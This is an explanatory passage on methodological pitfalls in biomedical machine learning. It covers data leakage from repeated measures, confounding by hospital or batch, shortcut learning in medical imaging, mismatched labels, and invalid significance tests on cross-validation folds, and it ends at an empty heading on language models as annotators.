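*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) compared four ways of splitting the same data. The data came from 72 people who had had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament 6 to 24 months earlier. Cameras and force plates recorded each person making 5 to 10 valid sideways hops on one leg, for a total of 623 hops. The models had to predict from a single hop whether the person was afraid of another injury, as labelled by one questionnaire item. Each group had 36 people, so guessing would be right about half the time.

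The first scheme split the hops at random into ten folds. The second held out one participant at a time, and the third divided the participants into three groups. The fourth, a nested version of the second, tuned each model's settings on groups of the remaining participants. The researchers tested ten models, five of which appear here with their accuracy.

| Model | Hops split at random | One participant held out | Three groups of participants | Nested |
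|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The random split inflated the accuracy of extra trees, a method that combines many randomised decision trees, by 25 percentage points. It inflated logistic regression's accuracy by only 6 points, just as duplicated records in Sharma's experiment helped logistic regression less than they helped random forests. When whole participants were held out, all ten models scored between 0.63 and 0.69, but a team using the random split would have concluded that flexible models were far better for this task.

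Karbalaie and colleagues recommend the nested scheme, but its results differed from those of the simpler leave-one-participant-out scheme by no more than about 0.02. A small difference is expected because the simpler scheme used default settings and so had no tuning bias for nesting to remove. The experiment is good evidence for keeping each participant's data together, but it provides little evidence about whether nesting helps.

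Even the lower scores may be too high. The researchers ranked 624 features once, on pooled data, and kept ten before making any of the splits. If the pool included people who later served as test cases, their labels influenced which features were chosen. The comparison between schemes is still fair because, as the researchers point out, every scheme used the same inputs.

Accuracy also varied widely from person to person. For extra trees, it averaged 0.67 across participants with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the model got most hops right for some people and most wrong for others. Treating the 72 people as independent gives a standard error of 0.34/√72, or 0.04, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.75.

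### Exposure and retrievability

A team can estimate how vulnerable its data are to leakage before it trains a model. Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, propose two measurements for studies of gene activity in individual cells. In some of these studies, researchers insert a DNA barcode into a cell, and its descendants inherit it. Cells with the same barcode form a clone. Models use a cell's early gene activity to predict what type of cell its descendants will become, and the correct answer is the same for every cell in a clone.

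Exposure, written ε, is the share of test cells with at least one relative in the training data. If a clone has *m* cells and the team splits the data at random into *K* folds, each cell's exposure is

ε = 1 − (1/K)^(m−1)

This is the same calculation as for the voice recordings above. With five folds, exposure is 0 for a cell with no relatives, 0.8 for a cell with one and 0.998 for a cell with four. A dataset's exposure is the average over all its cells.

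Retrievability, written *r*, is the share of exposed cells whose closest match in the training data is a relative:

r = exposed cells whose nearest training cell is a relative / all exposed cells

Multiplying ε by *r* gives the share of test cells for which a model could get the answer by copying the cell's nearest neighbour. In the voice example, ε was 0.998 and *r* was 0.9, so the share was about 0.9.

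Cang and Sun compared random and clone-grouped splits in three datasets. The last column shows how much a logistic regression model's prediction error rose when they held out whole clones. An increase of 0.1 means the model gave the true outcome about 10% less probability.

| Dataset | Cells | Clones | ε | r | ε × r | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellTag: connective-tissue cells reprogrammed into another type | 2,606 | 1,066 | 0.718 | 0.435 | 0.312 | 0.102 |
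| LARRY: developing blood cells | 1,167 | 785 | 0.483 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| PC9: lung-cancer cells under drug treatment | 3,280 | 651 | 0.943 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

The cancer cells had the highest exposure but the least inflation. Related cells no longer resembled one another under the drug, so a model could rarely identify them. Inflation followed the same order as retrievability for all five types of model that used gene activity.

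Three datasets are a small basis for a rule, and the CellTag result depends heavily on a few large clones. When Cang and Sun excluded the 11 largest clones without refitting the model, the extra error fell from 0.102 to 0.004, below the figure for LARRY. When they instead refitted the models on cells with better-measured outcomes, it was 0.057. Further support comes from a comparison within one published study, where holding out clones lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in blood cells with a retrievability of 0.021 and by 15.1 points in reprogrammed cells with a retrievability of 0.409.

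Cang and Sun took 400 immune cells from the brain tissue of each of 85 deceased donors, 40 of whom had had dementia, and averaged a model's dementia predictions across each donor's cells. The model classified an average of 73.8 donors correctly when cells were split at random, but 59.2 when whole donors were held out, and the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.76. Calling every donor healthy would have classified 45 correctly.

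They then shuffled the diagnoses among the donors, which removed any real link between the cells and dementia. With the random split, the model still classified 75.3 of 85 donors correctly, while the grouped AUC fell to 0.49. The earlier 73.8 from the random split was therefore no evidence that the model had learned anything about dementia.

Predicting the donors' sex from the same cells gave 85 out of 85 under both splits, because sex-chromosome genes indicate sex in individual cells from every donor. Exposure and retrievability were the same for sex and dementia, at 1.0 and 0.439, yet only the dementia score was inflated. These two measurements therefore show the opportunity for leakage, but a grouped split is needed to measure how much the score depends on it. Cang and Sun also warn that a small difference between the splits in one dataset does not justify treating related cells as independent.

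### What the software checks

Cang and Sun's program, leakcheck, calculates exposure and retrievability in under a second for up to 60,000 cells. It needs a list of each cell's group and a numerical summary of the cells, but no outcomes or trained model.

bioLeak, the R package introduced earlier for its safe preprocessing, covers more of the procedure. It can build splits by subject, batch, study or time, or under several of these constraints at once. As the online guide to bioLeak shows, a separate function then counts how many subjects or sites appear on both sides of each split and stops with an error if it finds any. The user still has to name the right column. In one of the guide's examples, an analyst asks for a subject-grouped split but gives the row number as the subject, and the software duly produces an ordinary random split.

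After training, bioLeak runs several audits:

- It shuffles the outcomes many times and compares the real score with the shuffled ones.
- It tests whether the folds line up with batches or studies.
- It looks for inputs that track the outcome suspiciously closely.
- It searches for near-identical samples on both sides of a split.

The shuffling test reacts to any successful prediction, so an analyst cannot tell from a positive result whether a model is good or leaky. In simulated data with no real signal, the test flagged 85% of 100-record datasets in which an input revealed each subject's average outcome, and all such datasets with 250 or more records. It flagged 6% to 9% of datasets without this leak, but that rate rose to 84% when the simulated data contained a real signal.

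The search for duplicates in the ovarian-cancer data found 21,435 pairs of near-identical samples even when whole studies were held out. *bioLeak* argues that these did not inflate the score, since holding out a study keeps its own replicates together. But the search counted only pairs with one sample in the training set and the other in the test set, so the two samples must have come from different studies. Some pairs may be merely similar, since the count depends on the similarity threshold. If others come from the same patient listed in two studies, the score of 0.682 could also be too high.

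If the data do not record which samples came from the same family or machine, neither program can keep those samples together, and no audit can make up for the missing information. *bioLeak* acknowledges this and adds that its audits cannot prove that there is no leakage.

### Few units and wide uncertainty

Grouped splits leave fewer units, and some researchers object that the results are too imprecise, but most of that uncertainty exists whichever split the team uses, and a random split conceals it. Cang and Sun found that holding out whole clones made scores vary more between folds, by a factor of 1.3 in LARRY and 6.6 in CellTag. When they allowed for the similarity within clones, the 2,606 CellTag cells gave an estimate only as precise as one from 60 independent cells. Treating every cell as independent made the standard error 6.6 times too small.

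With small numbers of units, a fold may contain only one class, so its AUC can't be calculated. In another dataset that Cang and Sun examined, an AUC could be calculated for only 3 of 186 held-out clones. They recommend pooling the predictions from all folds before calculating the AUC, or using a score that works on single cases.

Holding out one unit at a time can also bias the evaluation. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) note that researchers often use leave-one-out cross-validation when data are scarce, because it keeps as many cases as possible for training. But removing a case shifts the balance of the training data slightly towards the opposite label. With 36 people in each group and one record per person, removing a fearful person leaves 35 fearful people and 36 others. A model that always predicted the more common label in its training data would score 0% instead of 50%. The team can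 avoid this by holding out equal numbers from each group.

Imposing several constraints at once can leave little data for training. The guide to bioLeak gives an example with 160 records from 40 subjects at eight sites. Each of the four folds holds out some subjects for testing and excludes everyone else at their sites from training. This leaves only 20 or 40 training records per fold, compared with about 120 if the split were by subject alone. Because each subject belongs to one site, holding out one site at a time would keep training and test data from sharing subjects or sites and leave 140 records for training.

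Repeating the cross-validation with new folds shows how much the score depends on the split, but it adds no new people. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* advises checking that repeated grouped splits differ, because identical splits only reproduce the first result. To test a score against chance, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) recommends repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of model, on shuffled labels. If the team used the labels to form the folds, for example to balance them, it should also draw new folds after each shuffle.

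### When the model will meet the same patients again

A grouped split can also be too pessimistic. For example, a watch may learn its owner's normal heart rhythm and then look for changes. It is meant to use patterns specific to its owner, so testing it on strangers would understate its performance. *Model validation in machine learning* accepts splitting by record for such personalised predictions and reserves splitting by person for claims about new people.

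Randomly splitting each person's records is still a poor test of the watch, because the model would train on some readings and be tested on others from the same day. Training on each person's earlier weeks and testing on later ones is closer to real use. The model should also beat a simple rule that repeats the person's last known result, since that rule detects nothing but is right most of the time if the person's condition rarely changes.

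Likewise, a hospital that builds a model from its own records for its own future patients needs to hold out patients and later periods, but it has no reason to hold out the hospital itself. Leave-one-site-out results matter when the hospital wants to offer the model to other hospitals.

Some of the drop under a grouped split comes from losing training data rather than from preventing the model from recognising patients. Holding out whole units may remove most examples of something rare. In the brain-tissue study, Cang and Sun also trained a model to sort the immune cells into eight types, a label that belongs to the cell and not the donor. Overall accuracy hardly changed when they held out donors, but for one rare type with only 156 cells, the share the model identified fell from 47% to 19%. They attribute this fall to the loss of training examples. A final model trained on all the donors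 might do better on that type than the grouped score suggests.

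## Models that learn the hospital, the batch or the wrong outcome

Holding out whole patients stops a model from scoring well by recognising people it has already seen, but the model can still score well by recognising where a record came from. This can happen when a team pools chest X-rays from a referral hospital, where nearly everyone has a certain lung disease, and a screening clinic, where hardly anyone does.

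| Source | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Referral hospital | 950 | 50 |
| Screening clinic | 50 | 950 |

A model that calls every hospital X-ray diseased and every clinic X-ray healthy correctly classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 people, or 95%, and its AUC is also 0.95. Within the hospital or the clinic alone, its AUC is 0.5, because it gives everyone there the same answer and has learned nothing about lungs. Grouping the folds by patient does not reveal the problem, because every fold still contains X-rays from both places.

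This is confounding because the source is linked to both the image and the outcome. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. The source can also be a scanner or a laboratory batch. Samples processed together share reagents and machine settings, which affect their measurements in similar ways (a batch effect).

### Pneumonia at two American hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used real data resembling this table in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers trained neural networks on each hospital's X-rays and on both sets together, then compared the networks' AUCs with those from ranking patients by hospital alone.

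| Test X-rays | Trained on that hospital only | Trained on both | Ranked by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.5 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.5 |
| Both together | – | 0.931 | 0.861 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed how well the network sorted patients within either one. The 0.931 is so high mainly because most comparisons between a case and a non-case in the combined test set pair patients from different hospitals. The same network scored 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana, but that estimate is imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH.

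To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test data. When one had 9% and the other 1%, performance improved on the internal test data but not in Indiana. The experiment was designed to vary only the prevalence at each hospital, so this is good evidence that the networks used the difference to make their predictions.

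### When each source has only one label

If the two 50s in the first table were zeros, everyone from the hospital would be ill and everyone from the clinic would be healthy, so "has the disease" and "comes from the hospital" would describe the same people. Any difference between the two groups of images could then come from the disease or from the place, and we could not tell which from the data.

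If all the ill people were scanned at the hospital and all the healthy people at the clinic, no way of splitting the data can separate the effect of disease from that of the scanner. If the team holds out the clinic, the training set contains only ill people, so the model can't learn to distinguish them from healthy people. Correcting the images until the two sources look alike removes the signs of disease as well as those of the scanner. The team needs different data, such as scans of healthy people from the hospital or ill people from the clinic.

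In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) name this problem as it occurs in collections where most labels come from only one or a few sources. They demonstrate it on one public database of mouse scans, MusMorph, using 5,814 skulls from 23 studies. One neural network classified mice as mutants or controls, and another predicted which of 16 genes or genetic elements a mutant's label named. Their accuracies on randomly chosen test mice were 87.2% and 84.8%, respectively.

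A classifier given only the name of the study each skull came from distinguished mutants from controls with a balanced accuracy of 87.4%. Most controls came from surveys of natural variation between mouse strains, which contained no mutants. The network misclassified only 4% of these controls as mutants, but it misclassified 68% of the controls from studies that had also supplied mutants.

Six of the network's 20 errors in naming genes confused members of the Sprouty gene family. Related mutations might produce similar skulls, but one study had also bred all the Sprouty mutants on the same three strains to compare them, so a network that recognised only the study and strain would confuse them too.

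Schuler and Schuler propose six checks, which need only the model's predictions and a record of where each sample came from.

| Check | Result in the mouse skulls | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate labels against sources | Each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study | Whether the model uses the source |
| Score a baseline that sees only recorded details of the source | 87.4% for mutant or control (network 87.2%); 72.0% for the gene (network 84.8%) | How much of the network's accuracy comes from the source |
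| Score the model within sources | Specificity was 80% overall but 32% among controls from studies with mutants | Whether any remaining success reflects the mutation or an unrecorded difference |
| See how much probability goes to labels from the sample's own source | 98.8% on average | That the model recognises the source, since one that had learned the biology would do the same |
| Compare the errors with the labels available in each source | 18 of 20 errors stayed within one study and strain; about 2 would by chance | Whether those errors reflect skull shape |
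| Compare error patterns in the validation and test data | The Sprouty gene most often mistaken for the others changed | Whether a stable pattern would recur in new studies |

None of these checks is new, as Schuler and Schuler acknowledge. They contribute the order, which starts with the table of labels and sources because that table determines which later tests are possible.

Schuler and Schuler then built a fairer dataset of 924 mice, with equal numbers of mutants and controls within each combination of study, strain, sex and broad age group. Retrained on these mice, the network averaged an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 within groups, so the skulls did contain some usable signal. When they held out one study at a time, the average fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. Mice with a mutation in one gene, *Shh*, had larger skulls than their controls, whereas other mutants' skulls were smaller or similar in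 size. A network trained without the *Shh* study scored at or below chance on it. It may have failed because different mutations can change the skull in different ways, so the result doesn't prove that the network had learned only a shortcut. MusMorph doesn't record which scanner produced each image, so scanning differences could also explain part of the signal within studies.

The mouse data are an extreme case. Schuler and Schuler have not tested how well the checks detect weaker confounding, and they do not set a threshold at which confounding becomes too strong to ignore.

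### Covid-19 scans and what has changed since

In 2020, many teams built covid-19 detectors from data with the same flaw. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. The search found 2,212 studies, and 62 passed screening and entered the published review. None of the 62 models was of potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge, which led the work.

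According to the preprint of the review, 16 of its 61 studies took their non-covid pneumonia images from a collection made up entirely of children aged one to five, while their covid patients were adults. A model could score well just by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images and could still identify which collection each image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997.

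DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical detector to find out what it relied on. Their positive images came from journal figures and websites, and their negative ones from a single American hospital. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. They then took the small markers that show the left or right side of the body and swapped them between positive and negative images. Adding a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of covid-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

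The half that remained in Spain was not all genuine either, because the model could also use a patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray, and these shortcuts can work in more than one hospital. Roberts and colleagues note that when patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front instead of the back, so the angle can indicate severe illness at any hospital. External validation, which many of the covid studies lacked, would therefore catch some shortcuts and miss others.

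Newer models train on far larger collections but still learn to recognise where the data came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten of the general-purpose tissue-image models it examined strongly encoded the hospital. When these models misclassified a cancer, it was often because the tissue resembled other tissue from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models in which standardising the stain colours and correcting for batch, even together, did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals.

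The main change is that researchers now measure the problem routinely and have benchmarks for it. One benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to test ten models retrained to be less sensitive to which centre the data came from.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that detecting the hospital in a model's internal representation does not prove that the model's predictions depend on the hospital. The review recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. It also reports a correction that cut one model's AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while its AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model could have lost a shortcut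 or real information about the disease, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are.

Some shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors often insert a chest drain for a collapsed lung, so a model can detect the drain instead of the collapse and be of little help with untreated patients. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on images and medical text, they measured 0.840 and 0.812. The narrower gap is encouraging, but the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from software. It had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected by eye. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors would obscure any difference between the groups.

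### Labels chosen because they were in the records

A model that avoids every shortcut can still fail if its labels measure the wrong thing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people starting cancer treatment are depressed, but their doctors record the diagnosis in only 80 of them. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has an AUC of 1 but finds only 40% of the depressed patients. Cross-validation can't reveal this, because the test labels have the same gaps as the training labels. A test at another hospital will also give a perfect score if doctors there overlook the same kinds of patients.

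In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues checked ten papers for this problem. The papers were published between January 2023 and June 2024 and covered decision tools that use the free text of medical records. In three of them, the model predicted an outcome that did not match the clinical goal.

| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict |
|---|---|
| Find depression that doctors miss in cancer patients | Depression that doctors had recorded |
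| Sort ear, nose and throat referrals by the hospital's priority rules | Past decisions, which did not always follow those rules |
| Choose the best treatment for a patient's back pain | The treatment to which the patient was referred |

In each case the team used the labels it had. The referral team judged that relabelling the old records would take too long, and the back-pain team had no data on whether patients got better. All three teams discussed the limitation in their papers but continued because the model could still serve another purpose, such as automating a slow process or showing that a new source of data improved predictions. A tool that automates referrals by copying old decisions also copies their mistakes, and Kernahan and colleagues object that the teams did not ask whether automation was worth having if it did not improve decisions.

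Readers could easily miss the problem. The back-pain paper's abstract refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", although the model had no information about which treatment was optimal. The other two abstracts describe their models accurately but leave out the fact that undermined the clinical goal.

Three out of ten is not a reliable estimate of how common such labels are, because the sample is small and covers one kind of tool. Kernahan and colleagues also had to judge the labels from the published descriptions, so they may have missed faults in the other seven. They mention a widely used American tool for identifying patients with high care needs, which was trained on insurance claims. People who need care but do not receive it make few claims, so such a tool can wrongly classify them as healthy.

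### Balancing the samples

Confounding by batch is easiest to prevent before the laboratory measures any samples. Suppose it has 48 samples from patients and 48 from healthy people, and its machine processes 24 per run. If it runs all the patient samples first, the effects of batch and disease can't be separated. Assigning samples to runs at random gives an average of 12 patient samples per run, but about one run in ten would have 8 or fewer, or 16 or more. Blocking puts exactly 12 patient samples and 12 healthy samples in every run. Randomising the order within each run guards against confounding by other patterns, such as the machine drifting during the day.

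Once the batches are balanced, a sample's run can't predict whether the patient has the disease. But the laboratory can't undo differences that arose earlier, such as one clinic leaving its samples unfrozen for longer. The batches also still differ from one another, so the model still needs to be tested on held-out batches.

Researchers can't assign patients to hospitals at random, but they can collect both cases and controls from each hospital. Schuler and Schuler ask every study that contributes to a shared collection to deposit comparable numbers of cases and controls, along with a record of the batch. If the data already exist, a team can discard records until the groups match, as Zech and colleagues did, but this leaves a smaller dataset. Matching works only for recorded factors, and only if each source has some people with each label.

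### Source-only baselines and negative controls

A source-only baseline is a simple model trained only on the hospital, batch or scanner, and its score is compared with the full model's. It takes minutes to run. In Zech and colleagues' data, the full model's AUC of 0.931 should be compared with the baseline's 0.861 rather than with the 0.5 expected by chance.

A high baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it. Subtracting the baseline from the model's score doesn't show how much of the score comes from biology, because both may be right about the same patients for different reasons. A low baseline is only partial evidence against a shortcut, because it covers only recorded details. The model's score within each hospital is more informative when there are enough cases to calculate it.

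A negative control is a test that the model should fail. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, and that the effect persisted after the researchers removed cues to the clinical site and the equipment manufacturer. A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, so the networks must have used something else in the image that was linked to it. The control doesn't identify what they used, which could have been an unnoticed trace of the equipment or a real feature of the body, such as signs of age or sex.

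Other negative controls alter the images. If a model still detects pneumonia after researchers blank out the lungs, at least some of its performance comes from elsewhere. For covid-19, Roberts and colleagues recommend testing on scans taken before the pandemic, where every positive result must be false. Passing a negative control rules out only the shortcuts that the control can expose. A model that detects chest drains would pass the beer-drinking test, because it would fail to predict beer drinking, but it would still be a poor detector of collapsed lungs.

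### Shuffling labels within sources

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels across all the records. Shuffling them only within each source keeps the number of cases in each source the same. In the first table, 950 people at the referral hospital would still be labelled "diseased", but they would be chosen at random. The team retrains and rescores the model on many such shuffles. A model that used only the hospital to make its predictions would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

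Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied this method to a study that tried to detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walked while carrying a phone. The volunteers with the disease were older than the others, and age also affects walking, so the labels were shuffled within groups of the same sex and age band. The real AUC was above 0.81, and the shuffled ones centred on about 0.7. To estimate the AUC without confounding, the researchers calculate

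AUC without confounding = 0.5 + (real AUC − *a*) × *s*₀/*s*

where *a* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the AUC after shuffling within groups, and *s*₀ is the standard deviation after ordinary shuffling. The result was about 0.66.

They also used the shuffles to check two remedies. After they matched the participants by age and sex, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5, as expected if the model could no longer use either. Giving more weight to under-represented people kept the whole dataset but removed only part of the confounding. When they used only two age bands, the test missed much of the effect of age.

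*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects that shuffling within groups does not fully separate the labels from the inputs. In the first table, 95% of people at the referral hospital have the disease, so most of them get the correct label back after the shuffle. Across both places, about 90% of the shuffled labels are still correct. If the two sets of X-rays looked identical apart from the disease, a model could learn the disease from these labels and score about 0.9, and the test would wrongly attribute that score to the hospital. By the same reasoning, some of the 0.7 in the Parkinson's study may be real signal, which would make 0.66 too low.

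The method therefore becomes less reliable as the labels within each source become more imbalanced, and shuffling has no effect on a source whose labels are all the same.

### Checking labels against a better measurement

None of these tests can detect a label that measures the wrong thing. To find one, the team has to compare a sample of the labels with a more trustworthy measurement. The sample has to include people labelled negative, because the missed cases are among them. In the depression example, a psychiatrist could interview 200 of the 920 people without a recorded diagnosis. About 26 of them (13%) would turn out to be depressed, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 18%. That is precise enough to show that the records miss roughly half to two-thirds of all cases, and it costs far less than interviewing everyone.

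Changing the label can also test a rival explanation for poor performance. Some of the Spanish patients in DeGrave and colleagues' study had positive laboratory tests but may have had no visible signs of covid-19 on their X-rays, which would lower the measured performance of any image model. The researchers therefore counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted such signs. The drop in performance remained, so shortcuts were the more likely cause.

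The better measurement has to be independent of the model's inputs. Roberts and colleagues found studies in which doctors had made the diagnosis from the same images the model would later read, so the model's agreement with those diagnoses was weak evidence that it could detect the disease. Sometimes no better measurement exists yet. No one can tell from a past back-pain patient's notes which treatment would have been best, and even a follow-up visit shows only how the patient did on the treatment they received.

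## Statistical conclusions from model scores and machine-made labels

A team can still draw the wrong conclusion from its results after splitting its data correctly, ruling out shortcuts and checking its labels. Errors often occur when researchers test whether one model is better than another, or when they use a model's outputs as measurements in further analysis.

### Why folds are not independent

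*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that wants to know whether brain scans or blood tests carry more information about the progression of dementia. Suppose the team has 1,000 patients and trains the same algorithm on each type of data, using ten-fold cross-validation. Each fold gives one difference in accuracy between the scan model and the blood model, and the team runs a paired t-test on the ten differences. The test divides their average by its standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary from one sample of patients to another. If the result, *t*, is above 2.26 or below −2.26, the team calls the difference statistically significant, because equally good models should produce a *t* that extreme less than 5% of the time.

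The t-test estimates the standard error from the spread of the ten differences and assumes that they are independent. They are not, because any two training sets of 900 patients share 800 of them, and each patient tested in one fold is also in the training sets for the other nine. If the sample happens to include patients whose scans are unusually informative, the scan model can benefit in many folds at once. The ten differences are then similar, and their small spread makes the average look more precise than it is.

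Let σ² be the variance of each difference, ρ the correlation between any two of them, and *n* the number of differences. The variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], but the t-test's estimate of it comes to σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, which omits the σ²ρ term. Running more folds shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n* but doesn't change ρ. The team can't estimate ρ from one run of cross-validation, because the run yields two figures (the average and the spread of the differences) and there are three unknowns (the true difference, σ² and ρ).

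### How often researchers ignore the dependence

Zeng and colleagues searched leading biomedical journals for papers published between June 2020 and June 2025 that compared models. Of the 1,875 they found, 54% did not clearly report any statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. In 210 papers, the researchers clearly described running a named test on results from cross-validation folds, and 204 of these papers (97%) used a test that assumes those results are independent.

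The share did not vary detectably with the journal's impact factor, its rules on statistics and transparency, or whether the researchers shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues blame a gap in training rather than carelessness, and admit they made the same mistake in their own earlier papers.

To measure the consequences, they drew samples of 100 to 2,000 records from four datasets, covering handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways. They made two copies of each sample and scrambled the same share of labels in each, choosing the records independently. An algorithm trained on either copy should do equally well on average, so any significant difference is a false positive. They varied the dataset, sample size, share of scrambled labels and tuning method, which gave 420 scenarios.

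A valid test would falsely report a difference about 5% of the time. The paired t-test and its rank-based counterpart, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, did so about 19% of the time after one run of ten-fold cross-validation. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new folds, the rate rose to 77%, and it approached 100% with more repeats. These tests treat every new fold as independent evidence, although the patients are the same. Running the test on individual records instead of fold averages raised the false positive rate further, from 24% to 38% after a single run in the metabolic data.

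Some of the 97% of papers may still have reached correct conclusions. Dependence between folds distorts the standard error but not the score, so a large difference may remain significant after correction.

### Correcting the standard error

Four of the six papers with a suitable test used a correction that Nadeau and Bengio (2003) describe in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. If *D* is the average difference and *S*² is the variance of the differences between folds, the ordinary test calculates

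t = D / √(S² × 1/n)

The correction changes it to

t = D / √(S² × (1/n + n_test/n_train))

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training records in each round. In ten-fold cross-validation their ratio is always 1/9. The table shows what happens to a comparison with an uncorrected *t* of 4.

| Cross-validation | 1/n | 1/n + n_test/n_train | Growth in standard error | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
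| Ten folds, once | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.45 times | 2.75 |
| Ten folds, ten repeats | 0.010 | 0.121 | 3.48 times | 1.15 |
| Five folds, ten repeats | 0.020 | 0.270 | 3.67 times | 1.09 |

With ten repeats of ten folds, a *t* of 4 would normally mean that equally good models had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a difference at least this large. After the correction, the chance is about 1 in 4. More repeats bring 1/*n* closer to zero but don't change the 1/9.

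Large differences can remain significant after the correction. Zaikin and colleagues applied it to their autism classifiers, which they had compared over ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation. A gap of 10.9 percentage points between two methods gave a p-value below 0.001, while a gap of 0.5 points gave a p-value of 0.82.

The added ratio stands in for the unknown correlation. Nadeau and Bengio assume that a model's error on a given record depends on the record and on the size of the training set, but not on which other records the training set contains. The correlation ρ then equals the share of the data in each test set. For ten folds this is 0.1, and ρ/(1 − ρ) gives the 1/9. If the true correlation is higher, the corrected test still produces too many false positives, and if it is lower, the test misses real differences. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits,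 whose test sets overlap by chance. It is only a rule of thumb for a single run of cross-validation, where the test folds never overlap.

In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the corrected test had a false positive rate significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with ten folds and 19% of those with five. When they simulated the data differently, the rate kept to 5%. Researchers can also misapply the formula by averaging the folds within each repeat and entering only those averages. The averages are more strongly correlated than the individual folds, so the false positive rate rises again.

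### Estimating the correlation from split halves

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP (Split-Half Repeated), which estimates the correlation instead of assuming it:

1. Divide the records at random into two halves.
2. Run cross-validation separately in each half and average the differences between the models, which gives one figure per half.
3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.
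4. Use the gaps between paired halves, which share no records, to estimate the variance, and use the resemblance between repeats to estimate the correlation.

Nadeau and Bengio had earlier suggested a related method that also compares random halves but, to be safe, overestimates the variance by design. In tests by the team that invented it, SHARP kept false positives near 5% in almost all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time.

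SHARP's drawback is that the models train on half as much data. If models need more patients to learn from scans than from blood tests, blood tests may do better under SHARP even though scans would do better with the full dataset. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the Nadeau–Bengio correction a reasonable choice for small samples. If patients have several scans each, both methods still need grouped splits, and SHARP must also keep each patient's scans in the same half.

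Older tests that account for the dependence tend to miss real differences. The 5×2 test runs two-fold cross-validation five times but uses only one of the ten resulting differences to estimate the size of the effect. It detected real differences 28 percentage points less often than SHARP. A single held-out test set avoids the dependence because one fixed pair of models is tested on independent records, but in a small study the result can depend heavily on which records the test set contains.

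None of these tests can show that scans beat blood tests in a different population, so the team needs more datasets to show that. Zeng and colleagues treat agreement across two to five datasets as informal evidence, and recommend a formal test across datasets only when there are more than five.

### Language models as annotators

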